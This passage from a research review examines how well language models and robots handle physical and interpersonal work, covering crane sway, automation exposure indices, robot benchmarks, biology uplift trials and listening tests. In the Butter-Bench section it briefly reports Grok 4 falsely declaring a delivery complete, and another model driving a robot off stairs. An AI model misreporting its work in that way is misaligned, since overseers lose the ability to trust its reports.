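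Once the crane turns, the beams begin to sway, both outwards and along the direction of travel. Operators usually reduce the outward sway by hoisting the load and the other sway by turning slowly and smoothly, according to *Behavioral Data-Driven Optimal Trajectory Generation for Rotary Cranes* (2026). A model can give this advice in writing. It can also calculate how long a full swing takes, treating the load as a simple pendulum:

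time for a full swing = 2π × √(L / g)

A load hanging from a cable takes about 2π√(L/g) seconds to complete a full swing, where L is the length of the cable in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. With 20 metres of cable, a full swing takes about 9 seconds, so the load reverses direction every 4.5 seconds. To calm the swing, the operator has to push against the load's motion. A push that comes more than a quarter of a swing late, or about 2.2 seconds, starts to add to the swing instead. It can easily take that long for somebody to type that the load is moving left, a model to reply and the operator to read the reply, and by then the load may be moving right.

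Sway can also make the earlier calculation wrong. On a 20-metre cable, an outward swing of 5 degrees moves the load 1.7 metres further from the crane, where the crane can lift less. *Mitigating Dynamic Tip-Over during Mobile Crane Slewing using Input Shaping* (2025) describes a test with a scaled-down mobile crane. In a run without software to limit the sway, the load swung further and further as the crane turned, until the crane tipped over.

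Stopping in time depends on all the previous steps. A prompt can include the rule that the operator must stop if somebody walks under the load, but it also has to include the fact that somebody has done so, which removes the need to notice them. The load also keeps moving after the crane stops, and a sudden stop starts a new swing, so the operator has to begin slowing down before the beams reach the landing point.

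Practical exams also leave out parts of the job. In an exam from NCCCO, an American organisation that certifies crane operators, candidates must keep a chain within a marked corridor. The examiners level the crane beforehand and put every target within its rated capacity, so this exercise tests little of the load calculation.

Software can control sway without using language. In *Semi-autonomous Teleoperation using Differential Flatness of a Crane Robot* (2024), 12 people steered a crane-like robot over a pipe to inspect fasteners of the kind found inside an aircraft wing. The collision rate was 33% with ordinary controls and zero when software compensated for the swing. Sway is harder to control on building sites because the software needs the load's exact position, which is difficult to measure on a long, flexible cable. Most automated crane control therefore plans the movement in advance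 instead of correcting it along the way, as *Behavioral Data-Driven Optimal Trajectory Generation for Rotary Cranes* explains.

### Tacit knowledge and Moravec's paradox

A skilled operator may know how far to push a lever but be unable to explain it. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't fully put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized the idea by saying that people know more than they can tell. In 2014 the economist David Autor applied it to automation and called it Polanyi's paradox. Programmers can't write down the rules for a task if the people who do it can't explain the rules they follow.

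Modern AI partly avoids the problem of tacit knowledge because it learns from examples instead of rules written by programmers. A model can recognise a face although nobody can fully explain how to do it. But the examples have to contain the knowledge, and written text mostly contains what people could put into words. Tacit knowledge is a problem for the benchmark too, since a prompt writer can't describe the right feel of a lever and a grader can't look for it in an answer.

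In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec described what is now called Moravec's paradox. AI often has trouble with things people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, and does well at things they find hard, such as chess. One explanation is that evolution has had a long time to improve seeing and moving, so most people are good at them. Mathematics is recent, and people differ widely in how well they do it.

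*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) uses these ideas to score about 19,000 O*NET tasks. The index has four factors: how much people's performance varies, how much digital training data exists, how much tacit knowledge the task needs, and how far the brain's evolved design gives it an advantage over a neural network. Management, science and engineering occupations have the highest exposure, while maintenance, agriculture and construction have the lowest.

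Schaal intends the index to measure how automatable a task fundamentally is, regardless of what AI can do now. But language models assigned the scores, and nobody tested a machine on the tasks. The low score for construction comes from applying the theory, so it can't be evidence that the theory is right. Schaal reports a correlation of 0.72 with Eloundou and colleagues' scores and treats it as support for using models as raters. Some of this agreement could come from physical tasks that score low on both measures, as it did with the reinforcement learning index.

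Crane operation doesn't fit the evolutionary explanation neatly. People evolved to judge distance and use their hands, but not to steady a swinging two-tonne load, which takes a highly skilled operator to do well. Software handled this part of the lift well in the aircraft inspection trial. Machines still have difficulty locating the load, the scaffold and the workers on a crowded site. The label "physical" is therefore too broad to predict which tasks will be difficult for machines.

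### Small actions within a task

In *The atomic structure of work*, Gao and Huang (2026) looked for such differences within tasks. They used several language models to split 1,961 O*NET work activities into 15,817 small actions, about eight each. In their example of a plumber repairing a burst pipe, the actions include taking down the address, calming the customer, finding the leak, cutting out the damaged section and collecting payment. They then used software to group the actions by the meaning of their descriptions.

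On a scale from 0 to 1, activities that consist mainly of physical work with tools had the lowest average automation score, 0.054, and planning and design had the highest, 0.499. Most other work was spread widely between them.

These scores also come from language models, which rated whole activities rather than the 15,817 separate actions. Gao and Huang found the same two extremes with GPT-4's ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, but those are model judgements too. They say the decisive check would be for experts or workers to rate the separate actions.

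A 2013 set of ratings has the opposite order, with physical tool work the most automatable and planning the least. Gao and Huang conclude that such rankings reflect the technology available when they were made. The 0.054 figure is therefore weak evidence about what future robots will be able to do.

Grouping by wording can also hide large differences. One group contained diagnostic actions, with verbs such as "inspect", "examine" and "review". These verbs can describe very different work, such as inspecting a crane's cable and inspecting a spreadsheet. When Gao and Huang divided the group further, the average score was 0.031 for monitoring physical equipment and 0.604 for analysing data.

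### Language models directing a robot

Some companies divide a robot's work between two models. A language model decides what to do next, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions into movements of the joints and grippers. Researchers can therefore test the decisions separately from the movements.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, October 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tested the decisions models make when directing a robot. The researchers used a small wheeled robot with no arms so that fine movement would matter as little as possible. Six models each directed it with simple commands, such as driving a short distance, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending a message. The tasks were steps in delivering butter to someone. Three people who had not seen the building's layout did the same tasks through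 a web page with the same commands.

| Task | Best model | Average of six models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which package contains butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms the pick-up | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
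| Complete a delivery from start to finish | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Across all the tasks, people succeeded 95% of the time and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded 40%. Better manual dexterity can't explain the difference, because people could use only the same commands as the model.

Many of the failures were in reasoning. When the recipient wasn't at the place marked on the map, no model asked where they had gone. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. In the route-planning task, models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the kitchen, even when a wall was in the way. Claude Opus 4.1 had the top score on this task, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute that score to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after repeated failed attempts.

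Other failures involved control or vision. While trying to get a better view of a bag, Claude Opus 4.1 turned the robot too far, turned it back too far and then gave up because it was lost. In another case, a model drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving it closer to photograph them as a warning to people.

Each model attempted each task only five times, so a score of 40% on a single task means two successes. Gemini ER 1.5, a Google model with extra training for robots, succeeded in 8 of its 30 attempts, compared with 12 for the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference is too small to show that the extra training hurts performance, but there is no sign that it helps. All six models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

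### Programming a robot dog

Writing a robot's software is text work, even though the software controls a physical machine. *Project Fetch* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an August 2025 experiment with eight Anthropic employees who had little robotics experience. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams of four and gave only one team access to Claude. Each team spent a day trying to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's controller, then with its own program, and finally without any human steering.

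The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Its advantage was largest in connecting to the robot and its sensors, where online instructions were numerous and sometimes wrong. The other team got stuck there until the organisers gave it a hint. The other team was faster at some later tasks, including writing a program to steer the robot, although its program was harder to use.

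Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude came closer. Its robot could find the ball, walk to it and move it around, but the team couldn't control the robot precisely enough to bring the ball back. The same team also made a reasoning mistake when it told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser caught the robot in time. Two teams are too few to give a reliable estimate of how much Claude helps, and the participants were used to working with Claude every day.

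In the first phase of *Project Fetch*, one of the two human teams used Claude Opus 4.1, which couldn't do the tasks alone and had trouble even connecting to the robot. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the programming tasks in a second phase, published in June 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7 working by itself, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. The four tasks that both human teams had completed took the team without Claude 361 minutes, the team with Claude 181 minutes, and Opus 4.7 under ten minutes.

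But Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but with poor control. People using the handheld controller had managed to fetch it in 2025 after some practice. They saw the ball drift, related the error to their last command and adjusted the next one, much as a crane operator does with a swaying load. Like Opus 4.7, the human teams had failed when they had to write a program to do the same.

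The obstacle may be temporary. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could do the same with more time and better supporting software. They also note that none of the tasks involved the hardest parts of robot control, such as developing the software that moves the legs.

### From images to movements

Vision-language-action models have to produce the movements themselves. π0-FAST ranked 18th on a 2026 NVIDIA leaderboard of such models, succeeding in 98 of 420 trials in one set (23.3%), 74 of 840 in another (8.8%) and 14 of 220 in the third (6.4%). These results show that a model can accept written instructions and still usually fail to carry them out, but they don't show how good the best models are. A success rate also doesn't separate reasoning from control. If a robot leaves a cup on the table,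 the model may have misunderstood the instruction, failed to see the cup or closed the gripper too early.

Some of these models are designed for laboratories, where the work combines following written procedures with careful handling. The model in *LabVLA* (2026) can carry out several fixed procedures in simulation, but the paper describes a substantial gap between its results and a system that people could trust with a real experiment. In a real laboratory, equipment drifts out of adjustment, materials vary and samples can become contaminated.

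### When a person supplies the hands

A model can guide physical work without a robot by telling a person what to do. The result then depends on what the person reports and how well they can follow the model's advice. OSHA requires much closer supervision of trainee crane operators. Except on tower cranes, the trainer and trainee must be able to see each other and must communicate by speech or hand signals. The trainer can notice a mistake that the trainee hasn't recognised, whereas a chatbot receives only what the trainee types or photographs.

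The best evidence on this kind of help comes from biology. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could also help beginners at the laboratory bench.

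One study recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, with 39 sessions of four hours each. They received goals but no instructions, and the people who assessed their work didn't know which group they were in. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

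Only four people with language models did so, compared with five without them. The models seemed to help more with growing cells, one of the core tasks, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

In a separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answered biology questions and did coding tasks on a computer. Access to language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares two groups' odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). Calculating the odds ratio for the laboratory trial as well puts both results on the same scale.

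| Work | Success with language models | Success with the internet only | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions and coding | over 17% | about 5% | 4.2 |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.8 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.8 |

The benefit looks much larger for computer tasks than for lab work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, draws a similar conclusion from the two studies. But the studies used different participants and tasks, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the need for manual work.

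The trial also can't rule out that models help with lab work. So few people completed the core tasks that the results are compatible with models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times as high. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a later analysis, they estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more participants reached the step with models than without. Models may therefore help people get further through a procedure without helping many more of them finish it.

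Part of the problem was the models' written advice. On one task, participants needed the models to analyse data and recommend materials, and the models often gave wrong answers, which greater manual skill would not have corrected. People with models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but asked for the right ones about as often. The models' high scores on expert questions did not guarantee good answers to the questions that beginners asked during the work.

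Participants may also have used the models poorly. METR points out that a trial like this measures a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it, and that 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image. If they had learned to photograph their work, the models would have had more information. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that people who uploaded more images did better at growing cells.

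Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, probably because videos show how someone holds a tool and how fast they move, which written instructions tend to leave out. The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and METR recommends running new trials about twice a year to check what benchmark scores mean in practice.

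## How much physical work robots can do

Text-only benchmarks leave out the physical part of a job, so researchers have to measure it in other ways. One way is to check whether any existing robot can do each task listed in O*NET. Legate-Yang and Massenkoff did this in Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) and concluded that robots can do about three-quarters of the physical tasks in the American economy, but can compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks.

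### Four levels of ability

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff define a robot as an autonomous physical machine that senses and acts. The definition includes automated car washes and warehouse arms but not surgical systems that a doctor controls throughout, according to InternetUA's *Роботи вже здатні виконувати три чверті фізичної роботи у США* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the index. Claude read each physical task's description and gave the task one of four ratings based on what robots can do today.

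| Level | Meaning | Example of a setting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Robots can't do the task | None |
| 1 | Robots can do it only in a place laid out for them | Factory assembly line |
| 2 | Robots can do it in a fairly orderly place | Warehouse |
| 3 | Robots can do it in an unstructured place | Public road |

최 (2026) reported for a Korean news site, in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, that physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours and that robots can do 74% of that work under some conditions. That is about 34% of all working hours (0.46 × 0.74).

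A task needs to reach only Level 1 to count towards the 34%. If a robot can fit a part on an assembly line, fitting that part counts even for workers who do it in a customer's basement. Anthropic notes that robots can do most of these tasks only in limited settings.

An occupation's score is the average level of its tasks, weighted by the time they take. If a delivery worker spends 50% of the day on a level 3 task, 30% on a level 1 task and 20% on a level 0 task, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.8, and robots can do 80% of the work in at least some settings. A second worker who spends 60% of the day on level 3 tasks and the rest on level 0 tasks also scores 1.8, but robots can do only 60% of that job. The score therefore combines how much of the work robots can do with how demanding the settings they can work in are.

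Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed to robots, but nursing and general repair are not, because robots can do little of this work even in highly controlled places. Workers in exposed jobs are more likely to be men and tend to have less education and lower pay.

### What neither robots nor language models can do

About 80% of job tasks, weighted by working time, are exposed to either robots or language models. Anthropic describes the remaining work as highly interpersonal or dependent on physical skills that robots don't yet have.

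The other figures give a rough idea of how that remaining 20% divides. Physical work that robots can't do takes up about 12% of working hours (46% minus 34%). Even if language models can't help with any of that work, at least 8% of working hours go to tasks that aren't physical and that language models don't cover. Much of this is presumably work with other people.

The 80% is a sum weighted by time and, like other such sums, doesn't measure the share of jobs that machines could do alone. In a hospital, a robot might carry meals and a language model might write notes, but a person would still have to persuade a frightened patient to eat.

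### Cheaper than a person

A robot that can do a task may still cost more than the worker. Suppose a robot costs $60,000 a year to own and maintain, and does 70% of the work of an employee who costs $50,000 a year. It replaces $35,000 worth of work, so the firm loses money. Even if the robot could do all of the work, it would cost $10,000 a year more than the employee.

The other tasks in a job can also raise the cost of automating it. A robot with cameras and AI can weld, but a welder also moves large parts, climbs ladders and checks quality. 최 reports that automating all of this would cost about five times as much as paying a person. Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on cost, and they can do 97% of its tasks.

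Anthropic estimates that if robot prices keep falling at their past rate of about 3% a year, the cost-competitive share will take 40 years to rise from 0.3% to 10%. A robot would then cost 30% of today's price. Prices would reach that level in about 20 years if they fell by 6% a year, and in under 12 years if they fell by 10% a year. A 20% drop in price, which would take about seven years at the past rate, would raise the share to 0.8%.

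The 0.3% covers only work that people still do, so it leaves out work that robots have already taken over. Factories already have 5 million robots, according to an International Federation of Robotics count reported in The Robot Report's *5 million robots are now at work in factories worldwide* (2026). The 0.3% is probably small despite this because firms have already installed robots where they are cheap. Once a machine does all the welding on a car frame, that work no longer takes up anyone's hours, so it drops out of the calculation.

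Regulations and customers' preferences can keep people in a job even after a robot becomes cheaper. But a firm may buy an expensive robot because the work is dangerous or it can't find workers.

### Robot capabilities and human abilities

Sartor and colleagues built their robot index from abilities instead of tasks. They used a language model to extract categories of robot capability from 78 research, industry and standards documents, then merged those categories into a list of 16. The list includes grasping and handling, moving over ground, planning a path, sensing touch and working physically alongside people.

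A second language model, GPT-OSS-20B, then rated how closely each capability relates to each of O*NET's 52 abilities, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (strongly related). It rated each of the 832 pairs 20 times, five times each in the role of a robotics engineer, an occupational therapist, an industrial engineer and a safety inspector. Sartor and colleagues averaged the ratings and divided by four to get a score from 0 to 1. An ability's total is the sum of its 16 scores.

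Spatial Orientation has the highest total, 11.75. Manual Dexterity has 7.00 and Written Expression has the lowest, 0.31. An occupation's exposure is the average of these totals, weighted by O*NET's ratings of level and importance, as in the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. The final score is the number of standard deviations by which that exposure is above or below the average across occupations.

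In the invented occupation used earlier for the Felten index, Written Comprehension has a weight of 12 and Manual Dexterity a weight of 4. Written Comprehension has a total of 1.06, so the occupation scores (1.06 × 12 + 7.00 × 4) / 16 = 2.5 before the last step. If the two weights were swapped, it would score 5.5.

Pile-driver operators rank first among 774 occupations, and crane and tower operators are in the top 20. University teachers of foreign languages and literature are last, and telemarketers are third from last. The table compares some job families on this index and on a version of the Felten index for language models.

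| Job family | Robot exposure | Language model exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Construction and extraction | 1.12 | −1.33 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 0.92 | −0.84 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Personal care and service | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | −1.11 | 1.45 |
| Legal | −1.43 | 1.39 |

Across all 22 families, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Healthcare and personal care are close to average on both, perhaps because they combine physical work with talking to people.

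The reversal is partly built into the method. Both indices use O*NET's ratings as weights, which must add up to 100%, so an occupation with more weight on strength and dexterity has less on reading and reasoning. To test how much their robot ratings add, Sartor and colleagues replaced them all with a simple rule that gave each physical or psychomotor ability a 1 and every other ability a 0. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with the original, so the rule reproduced most of the index without any information about robots.

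The ratings change how some occupations rank. Airline pilots and air traffic controllers rank higher than under the simple rule because robot navigation relates closely to Spatial Orientation and Depth Perception. Dancers and fitness trainers rank lower because their work depends on stamina and strength, which few of the 16 capabilities involve.

### Relatedness is not performance

The rating model was told to assume that the robot already has the capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and whether present-day robots can do the work. The pairing of dexterous manipulation with Finger Dexterity got the highest possible score, which is reasonable because the two phrases describe much the same thing. But the score doesn't show whether any existing robot has that dexterity.

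Dentists and oral surgeons score high on this index because their work requires precise hands and good eyesight, but close to zero on Anthropic's because no existing robot can do much of it. Bank tellers score lower on this index than on Anthropic's because their work depends less on abilities that resemble robot capabilities, but machines that handle cash already exist.

The formula also adds up capabilities as if each were useful alone. Sartor and colleagues acknowledge that it can't represent a task that needs several at once. Replacing a boiler pump takes vision, grip, tool use and planning, and a robot that lacks any one of them will probably fail, as in the O-ring model.

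Sartor and colleagues describe their index as an upper bound on where physical automation could affect work. This makes sense if it refers to their assumption that robots will gain all 16 capabilities. But a score of 0.92 for repair isn't a share of tasks or hours, so it doesn't set a numerical limit on what robots could do. Sartor and colleagues also say that readers should use the index as a ranking, not as an absolute level of exposure.

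### Where robots work reliably

A third approach is to assess how well the best robot does each task. Rivière and Denain (2026) did this for 14 tasks in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI. They considered reliability, speed, cost and transfer, meaning whether a robot can handle objects and places it hasn't encountered in training. They left out robots that follow a script or a remote operator, which they say are the large majority of industrial robots in use.

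| Readiness in February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture, cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Connecting cables inside a computer, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in the laboratory | Sorting parcels, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot use | Carrying a person through a building, delivering food |
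| Commercial use | Picking varied items in a warehouse, moving underwater |

All three tasks that consist mainly of getting from place to place are in pilot or commercial use. Of the other 11 tasks, only warehouse picking has reached that stage. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation requires less precision. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

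Robots handle objects best where the firm controls the surroundings. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks thousands of kinds of items at close to human speed, but it works in an area without people and requests help when it can't handle an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems succeed more than 99% of the time. At 99% reliability, a robot that handles 1,000 items a day would still fail on ten of them, compared with 50 at 95%.

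Robots can also fold towels well. Robots from DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 of them for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed a quality check. But towels are all much the same shape. Robots from another company, Physical Intelligence, succeeded with 95% of T-shirts and shorts and 75% of harder items such as jeans.

For furniture assembly, the closest demonstration Rivière and Denain found was a robot that held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. The robot could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles. A task rating based on this demonstration would depend on whether the rater gave credit for holding a plank.

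Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations involve a robot trained for one task in one setting, and they advise readers not to assume that it would work elsewhere. In one demonstration, a robot unlocked a door without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that it had learned that particular lock. One exception is a robot that Physical Intelligence trained to tidy bedrooms, using data from about 104 homes. It could then tidy homes it had not seen, though often not on the first try.

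Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain argue that a robot can compensate by working 20 hours a day, but this makes up for only part of the difference. In 20 hours, a robot that is four times slower than a person does five hours' worth of human work, which is less than an eight-hour shift. The slower pace may not matter for laundry at home, because the owner can do something else in the meantime.

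Robotics has advanced since the review. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) notes that Astra, a general-purpose model, has beaten the best specialised robot models at handling objects. The readiness levels for these tasks may already be too low.

Handling objects also matters most to the ranking by Sartor and colleagues. When they removed all four capabilities that involve it, occupations moved by an average of 11.6 percentile points, compared with 3.8 when they removed the two that involve moving around. Much of the exposure in their index therefore depends on handling objects, which is what robots were worst at in Epoch AI's review.

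### Checking the ratings

Both indices rely on a language model's reading of short written descriptions, so they share a weakness with text-only benchmarks. O*NET may describe a task in one sentence that doesn't mention a narrow crawl space or a rusted bolt. Bhamidipaty and colleagues also found that a model can reason well about a written situation and then misunderstand it when controlling a simulated robot.

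To check the model's ratings, Sartor and colleagues had seven people rate 50 of the 832 pairs without seeing its scores. The correlation was 0.76, so people and the model mostly agreed about which pairs were more closely related, but people gave higher ratings than the model to 82% of the pairs. The test was small, and because the ratings measure only relatedness, even perfect agreement would not show that a robot can do physical work.

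Another language model, Qwen3-14B, ranked occupations almost identically (correlation 0.98), although its ratings of individual pairs agreed less closely (0.81). The similar rankings offer only limited reassurance, because the simple rule of ones and zeros also came close to the original ranking. O*NET's weights largely determine the ranking, so two models could disagree about many pairs and still rank occupations alike.

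Errors in level matter more for Anthropic's index, because its main result is a share of working hours rather than a ranking. When Lyu and Thompson had AI models grade written answers, GPT-OSS-120B's marks averaged only 0.12 points above the workers' on a nine-point scale, yet the share of answers it rated acceptable was 17.3 percentage points higher. Its marks bunched close to the pass mark, so small errors moved many answers across it. Something similar could happen with the robot ratings if many tasks are close to the line between level 0 and level 1. If Claude overrated robots on tasks that take up a tenth of physical working hours, the share of those hours robots can do would fall from 74% to 64%, and the share of all working hours from 34% to 29%.

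The two indices agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.78 across 774 occupations. An older index, which the economist Michael Webb built by comparing the wording of robot patents with job tasks, has a correlation of 0.79 with Sartor and colleagues' index and 0.70 with Anthropic's across 332 occupations. Patents are a separate source of evidence, so these correlations give the two indices some support. But much of the agreement may come from the contrast between physical and desk work, as it did with the exposure indices for language models. A harder test would be whether the indices agree when only physical jobs are compared, for example on whether robots are closer to replacing roofers or butchers.

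Demonstrations are better evidence of ability because a robot has to do the task, but companies choose what to film, and many videos are short, edited or sped up. Rivière and Denain give more weight to long uncut recordings and paid use, though some of their reliability figures come from the companies. Because Rivière and Denain chose tasks that had enough demonstrations, their 14 tasks can't provide an estimate for the whole economy.

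Anthropic also compared its index with employment history and found that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more, relative to other jobs, in occupations with higher robot exposure. One would expect this if the index identifies work that robots can take over. But exposed workers also tend to have less education, and their jobs may have declined because of imports, other machinery or weaker unions. The pattern supports the ranking of occupations more than the figure of 74%.

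The same history suggests that each year, robots became able to do roughly 2% of the physical work they previously couldn't do. At that pace, the share of physical work robots can do would rise from 74% to about 79% in ten years. General-purpose models could speed up progress, since the past rate comes mostly from a period when engineers programmed each robot for a particular job.

### Three results for repair work

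The studies disagree about repair. Workers accepted 69.0% of language models' written answers to repair tasks, the highest rate of any job family. Repair is also the fifth most exposed of 22 job families on Sartor and colleagues' robot index. But Anthropic lists general repair among the jobs where robots can do little of the work, even in highly controlled places.

These results are compatible because each study uses a different standard. A written answer passes if an experienced worker finds it usable. An occupation ranks high on the relatedness index if it needs the kinds of abilities that robot designers are trying to reproduce, whether or not they have succeeded. Anthropic's standard is that an existing robot can do the task, even if the room has to be arranged for the robot.

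A heating technician's job could therefore involve easy paperwork and rank high for robot exposure even if no robot could replace the pump. Combining the first two results would not change that. To find out whether a robot could do the repair, researchers would have to test the robot in unfamiliar houses and count how often the heating worked afterwards.

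## Listening and real-time conversation

Active listening involves several skills, and a transcript captures only some of them. For example, a heating technician might ask a boiler's owner when the noise started, and the owner might say "Tuesday, I think". A technician who listens well notices the doubt, waits in case the owner adds something, and then asks what else happened that day.

| Part of listening | What a transcript keeps |
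|---|---|
| Hearing tone and hesitation | The words, plus any note such as "crying" that someone else has added |
| Choosing when to speak | The order of the turns, but rarely the pauses and overlaps |
| Asking for what is missing | The question, and the reply to it if the test goes on that long |
| Remembering | Nearly everything, in a form the model can reread |
| Leaving the speaker feeling understood | The listener's words, but not their effect |

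SAFI's Active Listening score of 42.2 comes from single written answers, so it could reflect only what is in the right-hand column. Voice systems and live participants provide evidence about the rest.

### Choosing the best response to a vignette

Psychologists have long used written tests to measure the emotional side of listening. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six language models, ten times each. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests in earlier validation studies.

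Each question describes a situation and offers a list of answers. In one, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker chooses the emotion Alfonso most likely feels from options that include regret and relief. In another, a colleague in tears tells you that he is losing his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes. The options range from cancelling it and having coffee with him to saying that the meeting is too important to miss.

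Choosing a good response takes knowledge of emotions and of what tends to help. But the vignette states that the colleague is crying and the test lists the possible responses, so the test-taker doesn't have to notice the crying or come up with a response. The colleague doesn't react to the choice. The right answers come from experts or psychological theories, in this case a theory of conflict management. The models had their lowest average, 75%, on the test that uses this theory. Schlegel and colleagues did not use another test from the same set, which measures how well people recognise emotions from nonverbal cues.

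Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since the full question lists for three of the tests are online, but memorization probably doesn't explain the whole result. The models averaged 86% on a test whose questions are under copyright. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new versions of all five tests, which people found about as difficult as the originals, and raters judged 88% of its new scenarios not very similar to any existing one.

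This kind of knowledge seems to be a prerequisite for emotionally intelligent behaviour, as Schlegel and colleagues say, but it isn't enough, because a person can know that a crying colleague needs time and still keep looking at the clock.

### Medical advice with a real person asking

Vignettes also include all the facts the answer depends on. In a real conversation, the listener often has to get those facts from someone who doesn't know which ones matter.

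Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in 2025, in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain one of ten descriptions of a medical problem. Participants had to say which conditions might explain it and what level of care to seek, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they liked. The researchers also gave the descriptions directly to the models.

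| Who answered | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either question. Testing the models alone amounts to a text-only benchmark, and on the question about conditions they scored at least 60 percentage points higher alone than people did using them.

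In these conversations, participants often left out details that the model needed, and the model often answered without asking for them. Models also named relevant conditions that participants then left out of their final answers. Only the model's failure to ask counts as poor listening in the usual sense, but a doctor would normally also guard against the other problem by checking what the patient had understood.

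All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Developers can also design chatbots to reduce the problem. Researchers in Beijing consulted 20 patients and caregivers and 16 community health workers before building the chatbot described in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*. The participants had trouble starting a conversation, correcting a chatbot's mistakes and steering the discussion. The researchers then designed the dialogue to demand less of patients, and all eight pilot users reported understanding more. The pilot was very small, but the result suggests that better design could prevent some of the loss.

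Simulated users can reveal part of the problem. *DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) cites a customer-service benchmark in which text agents' success fell by 18 to 25 percentage points when they had to guide a simulated user through the steps instead of acting alone. But when Bean and colleagues tried simulated patients, the results did not predict the failures they saw with real people. This matters for the voice benchmarks below, most of which use simulated callers.

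### Feeling heard

A grader can judge whether a reply sounds understanding, but only the person who receives it can report feeling understood. In 2024, Yin, Jia and Wakslak compared replies from people and from AI, and varied what they told participants about the source. Participants generally found the AI's replies more supportive, but felt less heard when they believed a reply came from AI. When participants were told the true source, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and they felt equally heard by AI and by humans.

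Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how labelling a reply as human or AI affects how people rate it, in nine studies with 6,282 participants. An AI model wrote every reply, but the researchers attributed some of them to a person. Participants rated those replies as more empathic and supportive than the ones labelled as AI. The ratings fell if participants suspected that the supposed human had used AI.

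The same words can make people feel more or less understood depending on who they think wrote them, so a score based only on the words can't capture this effect. For the same reason, outsiders' ratings are a weak substitute for ratings by the people receiving the replies. The evaluators who found AI more compassionate than expert humans were third parties judging replies to someone else's troubles.

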